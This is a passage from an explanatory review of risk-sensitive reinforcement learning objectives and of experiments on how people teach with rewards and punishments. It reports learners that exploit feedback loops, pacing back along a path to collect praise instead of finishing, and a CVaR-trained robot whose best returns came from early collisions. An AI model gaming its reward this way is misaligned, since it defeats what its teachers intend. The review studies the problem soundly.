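Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a given fraction of outcomes, taken from the worst up. The gamble's average return is 0 over the worst half of outcomes and 3.67 over the worst three quarters. The agent starts to gamble only when the fraction exceeds about 92%. An agent that considers only the worst half would refuse the gamble even if the prize were 1,000, because the prize never falls in that half.

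These objectives also respond differently to a change of units or of the zero point. In pounds, the market trader's choice was between a sure 50 and an even chance of 110 or nothing. An exponential agent with α = 0.01 takes the sure 50 if it counts in pounds, but gambles if it counts in tens of pounds. Adding the same amount to both options does not change its choice. A square-root agent takes the sure amount in any unit, but it switches to the gamble if both options come with an extra 1,000 pounds, so that the choice is between 1,050 and an even chance of 1,110 or 1,000.

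| Objective | Certainty equivalent | Choice | Can an added constant change the choice? | Can a new unit change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.5 | Gamble | No | No |
| Exponential, α = 0.1 | 4.06 | Sure 5 | No | Yes |
| Exponential, α = 0.01 | 5.35 | Gamble | No | Yes |
| Square root | 2.75 | Sure 5 | Yes | No |
| CVaR, worst half | 0 | Sure 5 | No | No |

### Prospect theory

People's choices follow a different pattern, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979 as prospect theory and refined in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory (CPT). In this model, a person judges each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they already have. Losses count for more than equal gains, a tendency known as loss aversion. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020), which models two people leaving a room without bumping into each other, uses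 a formula of the form

CPT value = Σ (weight × utility of gain) − Σ (weight × cost of loss).

Both sums measure outcomes from the reference point, and the weights are distorted versions of the probabilities.

Changing only the reference point can change an agent's choice. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0, counts each unit of loss double, and does not distort probabilities. With a reference point of 0, neither option involves a loss, and the agent gambles because the gamble averages 5.5. With a reference point of 5, the sure option is worth 0 and the gamble is an even chance of +6 or −10, which averages −2, so the agent takes the sure option. If the agent expects 11 and uses that as its reference point, the sure 5 is a loss of 6, which counts as −12. The gamble averages −11, so the agent gambles again.

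*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) also describes how people tend to avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses. CPT models this with a curve that flattens in both directions away from the reference point. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure penalty of 5 and an even chance of a penalty of 11 or none, and it counts each loss as its square root. The sure penalty then counts as 2.24 and the gamble as 1.66 on average, so the agent gambles, although the gamble's average penalty is higher. Loss aversion doesn't change this choice, because it multiplies both values by the same factor. An agent that copies human attitudes to risk could therefore become less careful when its teacher uses only penalties.

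Probability weighting can also encourage risk. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, give a weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman recommend:

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1−p)^η)^(1/η), with η between 0 and 1.

At η = 0.61, an even chance gets a weight of 0.42, which lowers the value of the original gamble to 4.63 if gains otherwise count at face value. But a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055, so a 1% chance of winning 100 is worth 5.5, more than a sure 5, although its average is 1. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the same tendency in a small simulated world, where a CPT agent took more risk than an exponential-utility agent to reach a high-reward, low-probability state.

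Researchers use CPT to set an agent's own goal and to interpret what people tell it. KTO, a method for training language models, borrows the reference point and the unequal treatment of gains and losses. In robotics, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated risk-sensitive users who compared uncertain outcomes, such as routes with a rare chance of a collision. Programs that assumed users follow CPT recovered the users' rewards with substantially lower regret, the loss from acting on the learned reward, than programs that assumed users average over outcomes. The experiments are preliminary, and real users may not behave like simulated ones.

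### Learning a risk-sensitive objective

An ordinary agent can learn averages one step at a time. It keeps an estimate V(s) of what each state is worth, and after each step it computes a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is positive when the step went better than the estimate implied. The agent moves V(s) by a small fraction of δ, and over many visits the upward and downward moves balance at the average.

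The agent becomes cautious if it multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, for some κ between 0 and 1. Its estimate of the gamble, V, then settles where the upward pull, ½(1 − κ)(11 − V), equals the downward pull, ½(1 + κ)V, which gives V = 5.5(1 − κ). Even a κ of 0.1 makes the agent prefer the sure 5, because it lowers V to 4.95. As κ approaches 1, V approaches 0, the worst outcome. The estimate for the sure option still settles at 5 for any κ below 1, because a constant reward eventually produces no errors.

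Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, pass the prediction error through a utility function, which can be curved as well as kinked. This in effect distorts both the rewards and the probabilities, so a suitable function can reproduce key features of prospect theory. The method fitted people's choices in an investment task significantly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in processing reward.

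A common method for optimizing CVaR is a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each state. The agent runs many episodes and keeps the fraction with the lowest returns. It then makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below the highest return among them. The method uses the remaining episodes only to find the cut-off, so it needs a lot of data.

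Learning can also stall. Suppose an agent learns from the worst quarter of its episodes and gambles 60% of the time. It gets nothing in about 30% of episodes, so every episode in the worst quarter has a return of 0. Because these returns are all the same, the agent doesn't change its behavior, even though it gets 5 every time it plays safe. It can start to learn only if something else first reduces its gambling rate below 50%.

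Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) explain in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* that CPT is harder to optimise because the agent has to estimate the whole distribution of returns, and the best policy may have to act at random. Their method nudges all the policy's parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite one, estimates the CPT value after each nudge, and moves towards the better result. They proved that their algorithms converge and demonstrated them on traffic signals.

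### Plans that change halfway

An agent that minimises tail risk may make a plan and then abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose an agent maximises CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, and the episode starts with a coin toss. On heads, the agent receives 20 and the episode ends. On tails, it chooses between the sure 5 and the gamble.

Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes is the tails branch, so the agent compares the averages within that branch, 5.5 for the gamble and 5 for the safe option, and plans to gamble. Once the coin has landed on tails, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is the losing side, which is worth 0, so the agent takes the sure 5 instead. This time inconsistency makes the agent's behaviour depend on when it last reconsidered its plan.

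Exponential utility avoids the problem if there is no discounting. The reward already collected multiplies exp(−αx) by the same factor for every option, so it can't change their order. For CVaR, the usual remedy is to measure risk again at every step. The agent then plans on the tails branch being worth 5, because it knows it will play safe there. In *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, Kose and Ruszczynski (2020) developed learning methods for these step-by-step risk measures, proved that the methods converge, and tried them on a complex transportation problem.

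Measuring risk at every step gives a different objective from measuring it over the total reward. If an agent tosses two coins and wins 10 for each head, the worst half of its totals averages 5. If risk is measured at each toss instead, each coin is worth 0 because its worst half is tails, so the pair is worth 0. Over a long task, counting only the worst outcomes at each step can make almost any uncertain action look bad.

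CPT presents a similar dilemma. Ordinary planning relies on a Bellman equation, which defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. According to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018), finding such an equation for the CPT value of the total reward looks very difficult. The sum of each period's CPT value does have a Bellman equation, but maximizing that sum is a different goal from maximizing the CPT value of the total.

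### A robot in a crowd

Markowitz and colleagues compared the average, CVaR and CPT as objectives applied to a simulated robot's whole-episode return. The robot must get through ten moving pedestrians, who cannot see it, to reach a goal 10 units away. It receives a reward of 0.1 for each unit of progress and a small penalty for time. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits someone or runs out of time. A collision carries no separate penalty, so the robot loses only the reward it could still have earned for further progress.

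The robot's neural network first learned to maximise the average return with a standard algorithm. Markowitz and colleagues then froze all but the last layer, reset that layer and retrained it for each objective in turn, using the worst 25% of episodes for CVaR. For CPT, they set the reference point at the reward for getting halfway, minus a time allowance that grew with the robot's progress. A fixed allowance would have given a robot that crashed quickly credit for saving time.

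| Objective | Average return | Reached the goal | 1% of returns fell below | Reached the goal, 11–15 pedestrians | 1% fell below, 11–15 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.418 | 29.4% | −0.172 | 18.8% | −0.066 |
| CPT | 0.432 | 34.3% | −0.085 | 24.0% | −0.123 |
| CVaR | 0.262 | 2.8% | −0.029 | 1.8% | −0.020 |

Over 5,000 test runs, the CPT robot moved slightly more slowly than the robot trained to maximise average return and got further before colliding. It also had a higher average return, so training had not found the best policy for the other robot's objective. Some of the CPT robot's advantage may therefore come from how training went rather than from CPT. In the more crowded tests, the CPT robot still reached the goal more often, but its worst 1% of returns became worse than the other robot's.

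The CVaR robot had the best worst-case returns but almost never reached the goal. Its episodes were also the shortest, at 8.6 time units against 10.3 for the average-maximising robot, which suggests that most of them ended in early collisions. The lowest returns came from spending a long time without making progress, and a collision stopped the time penalty. A risk-averse objective avoids outcomes that the reward penalises, and this reward had no separate penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

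### Bending each step or bending the total

Applying a concave function to each reward as it arrives produces an ordinary reward, which avoids the need for these special algorithms but changes the goal. Compare a stream of 4 and then 4 with a stream of 8 and then 0. Both total 8, and neither involves chance. The square root of the total is 2.83 in both cases. If the designer takes the square root of each step's reward instead, the even stream scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the uneven one scores 2.83. The per-step version therefore penalises unevenness over time, even when there is no risk.

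Summing the square roots of the rewards also handles repeated risks badly. Over 100 independent rounds of the original choice, always gambling gives a total of about 550, give or take 55, while always playing safe gives 500. If the agent maximizes the square root of the total, the gambles are worth about as much as a guaranteed 549, so it takes them. If it maximizes the sum of square roots, gambling scores 166 and playing safe scores 224, so it turns down every gamble, even though repetition has removed most of the risk.

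With penalties, a per-step curve favors spreading harm out. Under 1 − exp(−x), a single penalty of 4 scores −53.6, while four penalties of 1 score −6.9 in total, about an eighth as much for the same damage. If the designer wants the curve to apply to the total, the state has to include the running total, as in the earlier square-root repair.

An agent that weights its prediction errors still learns the plain total when outcomes are certain, because the errors shrink to zero. It therefore values rewards of 4 and 4 the same as 8 and 0, and becomes cautious only when outcomes vary by chance.

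### Loss aversion between objectives

Concave functions can also limit how far an agent trades one objective against another. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested this in tasks where an agent can finish faster by causing side effects. One reward scores the task and another penalises the side effects. The most successful of their functions, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), is

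f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

The agent estimates the long-run value of each objective separately, applies f to each estimate and adds the results. Suppose an action is worth +3 for the task and −1 for side effects. A linear agent adds these to get +2 and prefers the action to doing nothing. An agent using SFELLA gets 1.39 − 1.72 = −0.33 and rejects the action. ELA, an alternative function, uses the exponential formula for all values. SEBA, another alternative, leaves the task value unchanged and subtracts the square of the side-effect value.

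SFELLA applies its non-linear function to estimates that are already averages over possible outcomes, so it changes how the agent weighs objectives against each other but does not make it averse to chance. With a single objective, the agent would still prefer the gamble worth 5.5 on average to the sure 5.

Smith and colleagues used four small grid worlds from earlier work. In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one, which breaks. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick a dropped bottle up again. In Sokoban, the quickest way past a box is to push it into a corner, where it stays permanently. In Doors, the agent can reach the goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open, in 8 by closing them behind it, or in 10 by going around them.

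Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an agent that used an equally weighted sum and with a thresholded agent, which first tries to bring side effects within a limit and only then considers the task. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes in each of 100 repetitions. A separate score, not given to the agents as a reward, combined task performance with a heavy penalty for damage. The table gives average scores during learning, including those of a linear agent with its side-effect reward multiplied by 100.

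| Environment | Linear, equal weights | Linear, side effects × 100 | Thresholded | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 6.05 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 27.42 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.86 | 10.76 | −10.29 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.95 | 3.87 | 4.38 |

SFELLA beat the thresholded agent clearly in BreakableBottles and narrowly in two other environments, but failed in Sokoban. The equally weighted sum was a weak baseline. With side effects multiplied by 100, the linear agent scored higher than the thresholded agent in all four environments and came close to SFELLA in the three where SFELLA did well. These environments allow few sensible policies, so one large weight can select the right one. They are therefore poor tests of the advantages of a non-linear rule, though a designer would still have to find that weight.

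The thresholded agent did badly in BreakableBottles because it often stopped acting. While it was still exploring, any route to the finish risked exceeding the limit on side effects, so an agent holding two bottles could neither put one down nor deliver them. In some runs its task score stalled at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until around 4,000. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, which helps. With many objectives, however, every action may be bad for at least one of them, and a strongly loss-averse agent will then do nothing. The researchers suggest that the agent should ask a person for help when the curve rules out an action that a plain sum would choose and no other plan is available.

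SFELLA is also very sensitive to scale. The agent needs a task value of 0.42 to accept a side-effect value of −0.3, but about 194 million to accept −3. Multiplying the side-effect reward by ten can therefore turn a minor penalty into what is in effect a ban. In the experiments, this change raised SFELLA's score in Sokoban from −10.29 to 10.92, but lowered it in BreakableBottles from 6.54 to 4.44. Multiplying by 100 lowered the BreakableBottles score to −3.49.

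The zero point matters because the function changes shape there. SEBA, for example, assumes the side-effect value is never positive, but in these environments an agent earns a positive side-effect reward for undoing damage. Squaring turns a repair worth +1 into −1, the same value as the damage. At the original scale, SEBA scored about the same as the equally weighted sum in every environment.

In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues applied the functions to each step's reward instead of to the long-run estimates. SFELLA lost its advantage over the thresholded agent in BreakableBottles and did much worse than it in Doors. They attribute this to different speeds of learning and expect both versions to reach the same values eventually. But in tasks with several steps, the values will differ however long the agent learns. For example, a time penalty of 1 for each of ten steps scores about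 −17 if the agent applies the function to each penalty and about −22,000 if it applies the function to the total. The two versions therefore optimize different objectives, which may partly explain the difference in scores.

### Balancing food, drink and gold

Side-effect tasks have one objective to pursue and one to protect. The same researchers later tested SFELLA on a task where an agent has to balance several needs. The task took place in a small world with a food tile, a drink tile and a gap between them. Eating used up drink, drinking used up food, and crossing the gap used up a little of both. The agents' state included a record of past rewards, so it showed which need had fallen behind.

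An agent that maximised the plain sum settled on one resource to avoid the penalty for crossing, which fits the earlier result about weighted sums. SFELLA and an agent with a purely exponential function both alternated between resources and divided their time in nearly the same way, with about 57% on drink and 11% on food.

The two curves led to different behavior when the researchers added a tile of gold, which the agent did not need but could collect by giving up some food and drink. When gold was worth as much per step as food, both agents mostly ignored it. At 16 times that value, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and the exponential agent spent 40. SFELLA also gave up slightly more food and drink. The exponential function levels off for gains, so once an agent has some gold, more of it adds almost nothing, while the penalty for hunger and thirst keeps rising. As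 the researchers raised the value of gold, the exponential agent visited it more often at first, then less often.

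## Experiments with people: what teachers mean by reward and punishment

The agents described so far differ in how they treat risk and balance, but they all treat a reward as something to collect. Under this reward-maximising reading of human feedback, an agent whose teacher praises every step forward will go up and down the corridor to collect more praise. The teacher may only have meant that each step was the right one. Under the action-signalling reading, praise is evidence about which action the teacher thinks is correct, so the agent has no reason to go back for more.

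*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports seven experiments that tested which reading fits human teachers. The researchers recruited 741 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog or, in one experiment, a virtual child.

### Two kinds of learner

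The reward-maximising learner is an ordinary reinforcement learner that treats the teacher's feedback as its reward, so it chooses the actions that lead to the highest return.

The action-signalling learner doesn't add feedback up. It starts with a list of policies that the teacher might have in mind, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

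Here π* is a candidate for the teacher's target policy, and f₀ is the feedback for the first action, a₀, taken in state s₀. Each further factor is the probability that a teacher with that target would have given that feedback for that action. In Ho and colleagues' version, feedback f runs from −1 to 1, and its likelihood is 1/(1 + exp(−2f)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + exp(2f)) if it was wrong. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives exp(2f), so praise worth 0.5 multiplies the odds that the action is correct by about 2.7, and a treat worth 1 multiplies them by about 7.4. If a dog goes back and earns the same praise again, it only becomes more confident that the action is correct, which it already believed.

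The two learners often behave alike. If the lesson is a single action, such as pressing a lever, the praised action is best on either reading, and the same holds if γ is near 0. They behave differently when the learner can return to an earlier position and repeat the praised action.

### A path around a garden

The experiments used a square of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and should reach the house in the top right corner by going up twice and right twice. The other four tiles are a garden, which it should avoid. Entering the house ends the episode.

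A teacher who labels actions as right or wrong praises each step along the path, scolds the dog for going into the garden, and praises it for coming out. The dog can then go up, up, right, down, down and left, which brings it back to the start with four praises and two scoldings. A teacher who saw feedback as an incentive would have to prevent this loop by withholding praise for the early steps or penalising wrong turns more heavily.

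Ho and colleagues prove that a fixed pattern of feedback cannot teach a reward-maximising learner the target behaviour if some loop is worth more to the learner than that behaviour. A loop can yield a net gain per lap without meeting this condition.

In Experiment 1a, 39 people judged 24 isolated moves that covered every tile and direction (one more person was excluded because of a technical error). Each move came from a differently coloured dog, so no dog could exploit the feedback. Participants answered on a slider with five marked points: a mild but uncomfortable shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (0.5) and a few treats (1). The instructions described the scale as balanced around its midpoint.

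Thirty-six of the 39 participants produced at least one positive reward cycle by a test that did not rely on the slider's numbers. For two-step loops along the path, the test required positive feedback for both moves. For longer loops through the garden, it used the participants' own judgements of whether a dog would prefer that mixture of feedback to nothing. On the slider's numbers, the dog gained an average of +1.20 from the six-step loop (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61). The stricter condition held for 38 of the 39 participants. When Ho and colleagues calculated the best policy for a reward-maximising dog at γ = 0.99, the dog retraced its steps under those participants' feedback.

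These teachers used different methods. A cluster analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of feedback, found 15 who rewarded correct actions and penalised wrong ones. Another 16 marked permissible places by rewarding the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Eight fell into smaller groups. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, used a different measure of similarity and found groups of 17, 17 and 5. Only one person gave the pattern of feedback that a reward-maximising dog would need.

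Rewarding places creates even worse loops than rewarding correct actions. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, pacing back and forth for ever is worth 4.74 if only forward steps earn 1, and 10 if steps in both directions do. Rewarding places doesn't suit the simple action-signalling learner either, because it can't tell which direction leads to the house if both are rewarded. Most of the teachers had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when they described the goal beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or expected the dog to see path and garden as two kinds of place.

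People might see a shock or a treat as an incentive, and scolding or praise as a comment, so Experiment 1b tested the two kinds separately. Forty people used a physical scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and 36 of them produced a cycle. Another 40 used a verbal scale that ran from a harsh scolding to strong praise, and 35 of them produced one. Loops through the garden were somewhat more common with the physical scale (27 people against 22), but the groups were too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance.

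### A scolding plus a praise is not zero

After Experiment 1a, Ho and colleagues asked participants whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback, in which the penalties came first, to getting nothing. The table also shows what each sequence would total on the slider's scale.

| Sequence | Slider total | Dog prefers nothing | No preference | Dog prefers the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
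| 2 scoldings, 2 praises | 0 | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 2 scoldings, 1 biscuit | 0 | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 1 shock, 1 biscuit | 0 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 shock, 2 praises | 0 | 20 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 scoldings, 3 praises | +0.5 | 7 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 shock, 3 praises | +0.5 | 16 | 1 | 22 |
| 2 scoldings, 4 praises | +1 | 3 | 1 | 35 |
| 1 shock, 2 biscuits | +1 | 10 | 2 | 27 |

Four of the sequences total zero, so someone who added the slider values would expect the dog to be indifferent to each. At most 7 of the 39 participants gave that answer for any sequence. Most thought that two scoldings and two praises would leave the dog better off. They were evenly split, 16 to 16, on a shock and a biscuit, and slightly more of them saw a shock with two praises as a loss than as a gain.

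The answers don't fit loss aversion either, because under loss aversion two scoldings would outweigh two praises. People may have thought that a dog would rather have any attention than be ignored, or that praise at the end makes up for an earlier scolding. Ho and colleagues reported in 2015 that additional questions confirmed that people read the scale as symmetrical. The even split over shock and biscuit is consistent with that, but the answers about scoldings and praise are not.

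A programmer who codes a scolding as −0.5 and a shock as −1 is therefore treating two scoldings as equal to one shock, which many teachers would reject. No other pair of numbers would suit everyone, since people disagreed about whether the same shock outweighed the same biscuit. However, the questions were about what the dog would like, and a teacher who scolds to mean "wrong way" may not be thinking about how unpleasant the scolding is.

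### Do teachers adapt?

A teacher might praise the early steps at first and withdraw the praise once the dog has learned them. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained one dog for eight "game days". Whatever they did, the dog followed a script in which it moved at random at first, improved, performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step loop on day 8. No participant rated it as completely unresponsive to their feedback.

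Rewards for the early steps fell slightly over the days, but the total reward for the loop still averaged +0.67 on day 8 and was positive for 24 of the 37 participants. Experiment 2b lengthened the run of perfect days to seven, with 41 new participants. The loop's total reward then averaged +0.19, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.55, so the average gain may have been zero.

Ho and colleagues reply that rewards for the early steps stayed clearly positive, that other loops may have survived, and that a teacher who wanted to remove the loop could have made its total negative. This is still their weakest evidence against the incentive account. Rewards could fall because teachers were weaning the dog off treats, or because their feedback depended on the learner's current skill.

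In Experiment 3 the learners actually learned from the feedback. Each of its three versions had 180 participants, 30 for each of six learners. Four learners maximised reward. Two of these were model-free and learned each action's value by trial and error, and two were model-based and used a map of the task to plan. Each type included a neutral learner and an optimistic one, which assumed that untried actions would earn high rewards. The other two were action-signalling learners. One started with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely, and the other included only the 398 that would be best if every tile were simply good, bad or neutral.

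Before involving people, Ho and colleagues tested every learner with 1,000 simulated teachers of each of two types. The first type rewarded only arrival at the house and penalised garden tiles and backward steps. These teachers taught all six learners the task. Teachers of the second type, which also rewarded every correct step, succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners.

Human teachers got all six learners to stay mostly on the path, but only the action-signalling learners consistently went into the house. The others tended to walk along the path, turn back before the end and collect the rewards again. The model-based learners, which are better at maximising reward, finished less often than the model-free ones in all three versions. The pattern was much the same whether the dog sometimes explored at random or always followed its current policy. It was also similar when the learner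 was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

The teachers did not cut their rewards for the early steps when a learner exploited them. In the first version they gave the model-based dogs slightly more than the model-free ones, and in the second they gave reward-maximising dogs more for the later of the early steps. The published comparison covers rewards for correct steps, so teachers may have scolded backtracking more harshly, but any harsher scolding wasn't enough to get the dogs into the house.

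This persistence doesn't prove that the teachers meant their feedback as a message. Someone may intend a biscuit as a reward and fail to foresee the loop, or fail to see why the dog keeps turning round. Ho and colleagues note that people who understand reinforcement learning often make the same mistake, as the designers of the circling cyclist did. Both explanations lead to the same advice for designing an agent, since one that maximises such feedback will go wrong whatever the teacher had in mind. But they are different psychological theories, and telling them apart takes other evidence.

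The experiments also give little evidence of how often loops arise elsewhere. All seven used the same small layout, which Ho and colleagues designed so that a sensible way of signalling correct actions would create a loop. Participants knew that the learners were virtual. The learners had no motives of their own, whereas a real dog may get tired of pacing or want to be indoors. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create loops that their children exploit, and whether some settings would prompt people to think in terms of incentives. None of the experiments presented a learner as a robot or an AI system, and no learner could ask its teacher what a scolding meant.

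### Rewards for what comes next

Both models assume that feedback refers to the action the learner just took. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) found that people also use rewards to guide what the learner does next. If a teacher says "good dog" as the dog turns towards the house, hoping it will go in, a reward-maximising learner attributes the praise to whatever it did before. An action-signalling learner makes the same mistake, because it takes the praise as evidence that its previous action was correct.

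Thomaz and Breazeal responded by changing the simulated robot so that it could take guidance as well as reward. In a second user study, its learning improved significantly on several measures. The change gives teachers another way to express what they had been trying to say with rewards, which is a different remedy from interpreting the reward signal better.

Encouragement causes a similar problem. Teachers sometimes reward a struggling learner to encourage it, but an algorithm will treat that reward as approval of whatever the learner did. When Thomaz and Breazeal later added a separate encouragement button, teachers used the reward button less for that purpose, so their rewards better fit the algorithm's assumption.

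Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also report in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people adjust their teaching as they form an idea of how the learner works. This seems to conflict with the stubbornness of the teachers in Experiment 3. The two findings are compatible if people notice some things about a learner, such as its skill, more easily than they notice that it is maximising their praise. Participants in Experiment 2a, for example, tracked the dog's ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.95.

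### Punishment that costs nothing

A more direct way to test whether people mean punishment as a message is to make it harmless to the recipient. If punishment works only as an incentive, a harmless one should have no effect. But in the first experiment in *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020), participants expected harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, provided that they carried a message. In the second, participants preferred harmless punishments in some situations. Two further experiments found that people readily look for the message in a punishment and expect recipients to learn more when the message is easier to infer.

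These results fill part of the gap left by the dog experiments, because a failure to foresee loops cannot explain why anyone would expect a harmless punishment to work. But they concern what people expect, and recipients may respond differently. The same caution applies to Mott and Solomon (2025), who compared punishments aimed at the person with punishments aimed at the act. When recipients mistook one kind for the other, participants based their predictions of the recipients' future behaviour on that mistaken belief.

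People may also learn about the teacher from a punishment. In research described in MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants read about authorities in hypothetical societies and saw them punish someone. Participants' earlier beliefs about the authority and the act influenced how much the punishment changed their minds about either. *What people learn from punishment*, a preprint on a cognitive model of these inferences, argues that observers judge the act and the authority's motives and legitimacy together. Someone who already thinks a teacher is biased may therefore take a penalty as further evidence of bias and learn nothing about the act. The action-signalling learner cannot infer bias from a penalty, because its formula assumes that the teacher always labels actions in good faith.

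### Payment or information

Ho and colleagues set out to test an old view in psychology, that people learn from criticism as they learn from touching a thorn, by avoiding whatever caused the pain. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that this view has led to disappointing results in several fields. Developmental psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s tried to explain children's socialisation by conditioning and later moved on to other theories. Biologists expected animals to reward and punish each other often, but found surprisingly few cases. Computer scientists built agents that maximise human reward, and the agents unlearned what they had been taught or learned unwanted behaviours.

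The main argument in *Social is special* concerns what happens when the feedback stops. Suppose a girl shares her toys because her father praises her for it. If she shares only to get the praise, she should stop once he is no longer there to give it, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has food. But children often keep up such habits, and the paper offers two explanations. The girl may take the praise as a sign that sharing leads to something good, such as friendship, even if she can't yet see how. Or she may adopt her father's taste for sharing and enjoy it for its own sake.

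This version of the communicative account goes further than the action-signalling model, in which feedback only marks an action as right or wrong. A toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing on a chair might infer that the counter he could then reach is forbidden too, and so is the shiny knife on it. To infer this, he has to work out what plan his mother was worried about. A learner that treats the scolding as a penalty learns only that climbing on the chair is penalised, and might climb anyway if the knife were attractive enough.

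Preventing loops also takes effort. Trainers shape animals' behaviour with food, for example by rewarding a pigeon for each step towards a button. But the trainer also has to watch for each way back and penalise it. Larger tasks need more penalties, and ordinary teachers are unlikely to keep track of them all.

The older view still has some support. *Social is special* cites experiments that successfully reinforced altruism in children, and most of its evidence is indirect. That evidence comes from imitation studies showing that children can infer an adult's goal, and the paper acknowledges that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with praise and punishment. Ho and colleagues also concede in 2019 that the two accounts overlap. Praise can easily mean "correct" because it is pleasant, while a shock used to mean "correct" would confuse almost anyone. The argument about withdrawn feedback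 is also weaker for a machine, because its designer can switch learning off when the teacher leaves.

### The same choice, different feedback

If feedback is a message, a good teacher should adapt it to what the learner already believes. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) tested this with 243 American adults. Participants saw 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern, each with two possible values. One object was worth 100 points and each of the others was worth 1. The teacher knew which object was worth 100 and had to guide a learner to it using only a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

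The learners were scripted. All of them first chose an object with no correct features, then one with the right shape, then one with the right shape and colour. Their fourth choices differed, but each had exactly two correct features and was worth 1 point.

| Fourth choice | Features right | Average feedback, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the shape, adds the pattern | 2 | −0.27 |
| Keeps the colour, adds the pattern | 2 | −0.93 |
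| Drops both, adds the pattern and tone | 2 | −1.32 |

A teacher who passed on the points, or who scored each object by its likeness to the target, would have treated all three learners alike. Teachers gave the harshest feedback to the learner that had found two new correct features, although praising that learner would have conveyed the most information. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers try to establish common ground first, and so discourage a learner from abandoning what teacher and learner seemed to have agreed on. A simpler explanation, which one critical trial cannot rule out, is that people penalise a step backwards.

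Under either explanation, this human reward depends on the learner's earlier choices, so it is Markovian only if the state includes them. It would also mislead an action-signalling learner that evaluated each choice separately, because the learner would count "bad" as evidence against a pattern and a tone that were both correct.

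## Experiments with trained agents: ways to read the same feedback

A designer must decide how an agent will interpret feedback before knowing who will teach it. Knox and Stone ran the main test of treating feedback as reward to be maximised, using human teachers and agents that planned ahead. Other researchers built agents that treat the same key presses as votes on an action, clues to the teacher's habits, or comments on the agent's current behaviour.

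### Predicting what the teacher will reward

Knox and Stone's experiments build on TAMER, a system they introduced in 2009. People react late, so TAMER divides each key press among the agent's last few steps, according to how likely each step is to be the one the teacher meant. It uses these shares to learn a function R̂(s, a), which predicts the reward the teacher would give for action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. This is the same as setting γ to 0, so the total reward from a cycle never affects the agent's choice.

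VI-TAMER learns the same function but uses it to plan. It repeatedly updates its estimate of the value of every state:

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In Knox and Stone's small maze, VI-TAMER updated every state about 40 times between steps. The agent's behaviour was therefore nearly optimal for the rewards it had learned so far, so poor planning was unlikely to explain a failure to reach the goal.

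Designers had already set γ low for human reward, apparently without noticing the pattern. Most earlier projects with human teachers used values between 0.7 and 0.9, at or below the bottom of the usual range for programmed rewards. One used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to about 13% of its full value.

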